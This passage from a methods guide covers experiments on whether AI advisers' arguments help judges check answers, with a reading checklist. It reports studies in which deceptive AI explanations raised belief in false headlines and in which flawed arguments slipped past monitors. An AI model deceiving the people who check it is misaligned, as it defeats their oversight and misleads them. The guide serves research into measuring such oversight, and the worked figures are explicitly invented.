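| It protects the judge from a wrong adviser | The judge alone, on items where the adviser is wrong | The judge does worse than alone |

A study of decisions can allow copying, but it still needs the copying rule as a baseline. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which people working with an AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two did alone.

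Papers often present evidence of better decisions as evidence of better checking. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) points out that studies reporting benefits from explanations also used an AI that was much more accurate than the people it advised, so the explanations may have improved people's reasoning or persuaded them to trust the AI blindly.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, appropriate reliance rose from 61.8% when people saw a single piece of advice to 66.9% when they saw separate advice, with explanations, for each type of input. The paper attributes the differences between its conditions to how often people followed the AI, not to how well they told right advice from wrong. The AI was right 75% of the time, so following it more often was enough to raise the score.

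### Cross the argument with the conclusion

The basic design varies the argument and the stated conclusion separately, using the same items throughout. In the chess example, the argument is "Diagonal moves keep the colour" and the placebo is a note on castling:

| | States "no" (right) | States "yes" (wrong) | States no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real argument | Clean | Not clean: the note contradicts itself | Partly clean: a reader may still guess the answer |
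| Placebo | Partly clean: the answer doesn't follow from the text | Partly clean, for the same reason | Clean |
| No argument | Clean | Clean | Clean |

If the conclusion is in a separate field, such as "Adviser's answer: no", instead of in the last sentence of the argument, the experimenter can change or remove it without touching the argument. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) used this method in *Faithful or Fabricated?* with judges that compared two summaries of a document, one by a language model and one by older software. The summaries stayed the same while the labels naming their sources were correct, swapped, missing or replaced by an uninformative badge. Any change in the verdicts beyond random variation therefore came from the labels.

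The placebo row matters because irrelevant material can improve decisions. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses an experiment in which people tried to detect deceptive texts with an AI's help. Highlighting random words reliably improved their accuracy, as did highlighting the words the AI had relied on. Without the random-highlight condition, a researcher could have credited all of the improvement from the real highlights to the information in them.

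The design also needs arguments for the wrong answer. If every real argument supports the right answer, a judge can score well by choosing whichever answer the text seems to support, even when the text states no conclusion.

Few studies fill every cell, but even part of the design is informative. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had 1,192 people rate statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true) before and after feedback from an AI. Some people saw only "This is TRUE" or "This is FALSE", while others also read an explanation by GPT-3. About half of the feedback was deceptive.

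A deceptive verdict alone raised belief in false news headlines by 0.71 points, and adding an explanation raised it by another 0.32. For true headlines, the verdict lowered belief by 1.72 points and the explanation lowered it by another 0.72. The verdict alone produced about 70% of the shift in both cases. Because nobody read an explanation without a verdict, the other 30% measures only what an explanation adds for someone who has already seen the verdict.

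The content of the explanations did have some effect. Belief in false headlines rose less when the explanation would not have supported the verdict even if it were true.

### Choose the items

The adviser's conclusion should carry no information about the right answer. The simplest way to ensure this is to assign the adviser's side at random on each item. If the adviser has to choose its own side, the study needs a conclusion-only condition to measure how much that choice alone reveals about the right answer.

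Some items should pair a correct answer with a faulty argument, because a judge can't find the fault by checking the answer. People may also tend to overlook such faults. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) describes earlier research in which most participants who saw a correct decision with a flawed explanation tried to reconcile the two instead of immediately doubting the decision.

Each faulty argument needs a sound counterpart with the same conclusion, or a judge could do well by objecting to everything. Errors that models make unprompted are the most realistic, but they can be scarce. Yeadon and colleagues found only 24 such cases in 237 solutions. A researcher who adds planted errors should report them separately from the unprompted ones.

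### Record a first answer and ask for the decisive step

Psychologists who study advice have a standard procedure for this, called the judge–advisor system, which *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* traces to Sniezek and Buckley. The judge usually gives an answer, receives advice and then answers again. If the answer is a number, such as the year the Suez Canal opened, researchers measure how far the judge moves towards the adviser's estimate. *Algorithm, expert, or both?* adapts the procedure to decisions with two options, and records the judge's confidence in the first answer on a scale from 0 to 100.

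That study showed advice only when it differed from the judge's first answer. Every piece of advice therefore tests whether the judge will switch, but the design leaves out cases where the adviser confirms a mistake. A study of oversight should include those cases, since confirmation can make the judge more confident in a wrong answer.

The judge's first answers let a study separate good changes from bad ones. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) sorts the cases where judge and adviser disagree. When the judge was wrong at first and the adviser was right, the final answer shows whether the judge accepted good advice. In the opposite case, it shows whether the judge resisted bad advice.

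Judges may change their answers just because they are asked to reconsider, so one condition should ask again without giving any advice. Yeadon and colleagues included this control for monitors that had seen only the solution. Compared with the control, revealing the correct answer raised the share of accusations that monitors withdrew by 41 percentage points on sound solutions and by 19 points on faulty solutions with right answers, where the accusations had been correct.

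Committing to an answer can have the opposite effect and make people stick to it. Research has found that people generally give advice too little weight compared with their own opinion, so a study that always asks for a first answer may underestimate copying. A separate group that answers only once, after the advice, can show whether this happened.

Finally, before giving its verdict, the judge should name the decisive step, or the first false step if it thinks the argument is faulty. The experimenter can compare the judge's answer with the known location, and its accuracy with that of picking a step at random. Tapwal and colleagues had judges write notes with quotations from the source, then locked the notes and based the scores only on them. This made the judges less sensitive to the labels.

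### A worked example

Suppose a weak model answers 500 two-option questions under each of the following conditions. The experimenter, not the adviser, decides which answer each argument supports. All the numbers are invented.

| Judge's accuracy | States the right answer | States the wrong answer | States no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument for the right answer | 86% | 41% | 68% |
| Argument for the wrong answer | Not tested | 22% | 53% |
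| Placebo | 79% | 26% | 59% |
| No argument | 80% | 25% | 60% |

The placebo never changes the score by more than one point, so having text to read makes little difference. When the advice is right, the gain is 86 − 60 = 26 points. Its parts are:

- **Argument:** 68 − 60 = 8 points without the conclusion, and 86 − 80 = 6 with it.
- **Conclusion:** 80 − 60 = 20 points without the argument, and 86 − 68 = 18 with it.
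- **Interaction:** 6 − 8 = −2 points, so the argument helps slightly less once the judge has the conclusion.

The interaction is larger when comparing right and wrong stated answers. The argument for the right answer adds 6 points when the stated answer is right and 41 − 25 = 16 points when it is wrong, an interaction of −10. Some of those 16 points may come from judges noticing that the note contradicts itself, so this interaction is weaker evidence that they followed the argument.

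The results look worse when the adviser is equally likely to defend either side. The judge then scores ½ (86 + 22) = 54% with full justifications and ½ (80 + 25) = 52.5% with bare conclusions, compared with 60% alone. Accuracy is therefore 1.5 points higher with the argument than with the conclusion alone. If 15% of verdicts differ between the two conditions, the margin of error is about 2.4 points, so the study hasn't shown that the argument helps.

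This is because the judge accepts contrary advice about equally often whether it is right or wrong, assuming that advice never moves the judge away from an answer it already shares with the adviser. Under that assumption, right advice corrects 26 of every 40 wrong first answers (65%), and wrong advice overturns 38 of every 60 right ones (63%).

In a separate test, the judge grades 120 faulty arguments that reach the right answer and 120 sound ones. It flags 26 of the faulty arguments and 22 of the sound ones, and correctly identifies the false step in 4 of those 26. If each argument has ten steps, picking a step at random would find the false one in two or three of the 26.

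None of the three claims passes its test:

- **Better decisions:** not supported. With an adviser who is right 85% of the time, the judge would score 0.85 × 86 + 0.15 × 22, or about 76%. That is better than the 60% it scores alone, but copying the adviser would score 85%. The judge beats both baselines only if the adviser is right between about 59% and 61% of the time.
- **Better checking:** not supported. The argument adds no detectable accuracy when the conclusion is uninformative, and the judge rarely finds a fault behind a right answer.
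- **Protection from a wrong adviser:** refuted. Wrong advice lowers the score from 60% to 22%.

The 76% figure is based on the assumption that the adviser's mistakes are spread evenly over easy and hard questions. If they fall mostly on questions the judge also finds hard, the judge will catch fewer of them.

### Why a gain can't always be divided

A researcher may want to report the conclusion's share of the gain as a percentage. Researchers in medicine and political science ask the same kind of question when they want to know how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate step, called the mediator. Here the treatment is the justification, and the mediator is the judge's knowledge of the adviser's conclusion.

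Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto call the effect through the mediator the natural indirect effect. Here, that is how much the score would change if the judge learned the conclusion as it would from the justification, while everything else about the treatment stayed fixed. In *Analyzing Causal Mechanisms in Survey Experiments*, Acharya, Blackwell and Sen (2018) propose a factorial design that supplies or withholds the mediator. This design identifies the total effect and the controlled direct effect, which is the treatment's effect with the mediator held at a chosen value. They warn that the design "cannot identify indirect effects on its own".

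The difficulty comes from the interaction. *Relationship between mediation analysis and the structured life course approach* sets out a method that keeps the interaction separate. The full version has four parts, but one is zero here because a judge who gets no justification never learns the adviser's conclusion. Applied to the invented results for right advice, the other three are:

| Part | Calculation | Points |
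|---|---|---|
| Argument without the conclusion | 68 − 60 | 8 |
| Conclusion without the argument | 80 − 60 | 20 |
| Interaction | 86 − 68 − 80 + 60 | −2 |
| Total | 86 − 60 | 26 |

*Guide to Decomposition of Causal Effects Into Mediation, Interaction, and Direct Effects* counts this kind of interaction as part of the mediated effect, which gives the conclusion 18 of the 26 points, or 69%. Crediting the interaction to the argument instead would give the conclusion 20 points, or 77%. The verdict is the same either way, so the choice matters little.

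When the interaction is large, the choice of which factor to count first can determine the result. In Garcia's experiment varying the working and the answer line, correcting both raised Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy by 98 points. The working accounts for 38 of those points if it is counted first and 5 if it is counted second. Its share is between 5% and 39%, depending on the order, and more data from the same experiment would not narrow that range.

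The sign of an interaction can depend on the scale. In the worked example, the interaction for right advice is −2 percentage points, but about +0.08 in log-odds (the logarithm of the number of right answers per wrong one). Anyone who claims that the argument and conclusion reinforce each other should therefore name the scale.

Leakage is harder to rule out when judges can guess the conclusion from a masked argument. Comparing the scores of judges who guessed it with the scores of those who didn't can overstate the effect of guessing, because easy questions make judges more likely both to guess the conclusion and to answer correctly. Assigning the arguments at random doesn't solve this, because the guesses themselves aren't randomly assigned. It is safer to randomise the stated conclusion and publish the score for every cell.

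### How many items

Judging the same items under two conditions makes a study much more efficient, because only the items whose verdict changes carry information about the difference. If p is the share of items that change and d is the difference in accuracy, the number of items needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level is

n = [1.96 √p + 0.84 √(p − d²)]² / d²

Suppose the argument raises accuracy by 5 points and 15% of items change, 10% from wrong to right and 5% from right to wrong. Then

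n = [1.96 √0.15 + 0.84 √0.1475]² / 0.0025 ≈ 470

Using different items in each condition would take about 900 items per condition to detect a rise from 80% to 85%. The number also depends heavily on how many verdicts change:

| Items whose verdict changes | Items needed for a 5-point difference | Items needed for a 10-point difference |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 310 | 80 |
| 15% | 470 | 120 |
| 30% | 940 | 230 |

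An interaction is a difference between two differences, so it has about twice the variance of either one if the two are uncorrelated. At the 15% rate, detecting a 5-point interaction would take more than 900 items.

The usual test for such data is McNemar's test, which compares the number of changes in each direction. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* finds that the test's exact conditional version needs noticeably more items than the ordinary large-sample or "mid-p" versions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, warn that the standard way of calculating error bars is unreliable with fewer than a few hundred items.

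It helps to run one condition twice before the main study, because language models often vary from run to run. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for analysing such experiments, notes that two runs of the same model can differ by more than the published gap between two models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses two samples from the same model as a null test, where any difference must be noise. It adapts an earlier method by Kaplan (2026), which also included changes with a known effect that a sound method should detect.

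Averaging several verdicts per item reduces this noise. In an example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), two verdicts per item cut the variance of the score by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of verdicts could cut it by more than two thirds. The remaining third comes from the choice of questions, so at some point adding questions helps more than adding verdicts.

Researchers who want to show that the argument adds nothing need to state in advance how small a difference would count as nothing. With 470 items and 15% of verdicts changing, the margin of error is about 3.5 points, so a measured difference of zero would still be compatible with a real benefit of 3 points.

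### Resample questions, not judgements

The formula assumes independent items, but three advisers' answers to one question are not independent, because a question that confuses one adviser may confuse the others too. If an argument's effects on the three answers have a correlation of 0.5, 470 answers give about as much information as 235 independent ones.

A cluster bootstrap takes this into account:

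1. Draw questions at random from the study, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original set.
2. Keep every judgement about each question drawn, from all conditions, advisers and judges.
3. Recalculate the effect.
4. Repeat about 2,000 times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Yeadon and colleagues resampled their 79 questions but not their eight monitors, because they had selected the monitors by hand. Their confidence intervals therefore apply to new questions but not to new monitors.

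Accounting for related questions can make error bars much wider. Miller found that it made them 3.05 times as wide on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, but only 1.10 times as wide on RACE-H, another reading test.

In experiments on people, responses are not independent, both because each person answers many questions and because many people answer each question. Danry and colleagues collected 23,840 ratings, but they used only 28 headlines, each with one honest and one deceptive explanation. Their regression assumed independent errors, so its small p-values overstate the evidence that deceptive explanations of other headlines would have the same effect.

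### What can go wrong

| Problem | Effect on the result | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The masked text still gives away the conclusion | The argument looks too useful | Ask a fresh reader, and a rule that can't follow arguments, to guess the conclusion |
| The edited text reads oddly | The argument looks too weak and the conclusion too influential | Make a similar but harmless edit to the full text |
| The judge already knows the answer | All effects shrink, and a wrong adviser looks harmless | Report how often the judge is right alone |
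| Arguments for wrong answers are weaker | The judge looks too good at resisting wrong advice | Give both sides the same writer, effort and selection |
| The full condition has more text or computation | The argument usually looks too useful | Match the placebo's length and the judge's reasoning limit |
| The placebo is obviously irrelevant | The argument looks too useful beside it | Compare with no text as well |

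Several of these errors can cancel each other out. A clumsy mask may leave the conclusion guessable while making the argument harder to read, so a plausible score in the masked condition doesn't prove that the mask worked.

Dropping the questions that the judge already answers correctly creates a new error. A judge who guesses will get some of the remaining questions right on a second attempt without any help, and the study will wrongly attribute those correct answers to the justification. The question-only score should come from new runs on the remaining questions, not from the runs used to select them.

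Weak arguments for wrong answers are the hardest problem to fix, because false claims may be harder to defend than true ones. Danry and colleagues found no significant differences between their conditions in word count, sentiment, reading level or subjectivity. Checks like these can rule out some stylistic signals, but they can't show how a more capable deceiver would argue. A result about resisting wrong advice therefore applies only to advisers about as skilled as the ones in the study.

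### A checklist for reading a paper

1. **Claim.** Does the paper claim better decisions, better checking or protection from a wrong adviser? Use the control that matches the claim.
2. **Judge alone.** Is there a score for the same judge on the same items without the justification?
3. **Conclusion only.** Is there a score for the judge with the bare answer or verdict? If not, the gain may come entirely from leakage.
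4. **Copying.** How often is the adviser right? Calculate what a judge would score by always agreeing.
5. **Choice of side.** Did the adviser choose its side? If so, that choice may be informative in itself.
6. **Reference answer.** Did the judge receive a correct answer from outside? If so, look for results without it.
7. **Right and wrong advice.** Does the paper report them separately? A rise in the total can hide a fall in the number of errors caught.
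8. **Constant verdict.** What would a judge score by accepting everything, or by rejecting everything?
9. **Faulty arguments for right answers.** How many are there, and did the judge have to locate the fault?
10. **Masking.** If the researchers removed the conclusion, did anyone test whether a reader could still guess it?
11. **Placebo.** Is there a control for extra text, and does it have the same length and style?
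12. **Computation.** Could the judge have done as well with a second look or a longer time to think?
13. **Sample.** How many separate questions are there, as opposed to judgements? Do the error bars account for questions that appear more than once?
14. **Null results.** If the paper reports no difference, how large a difference could it have missed?
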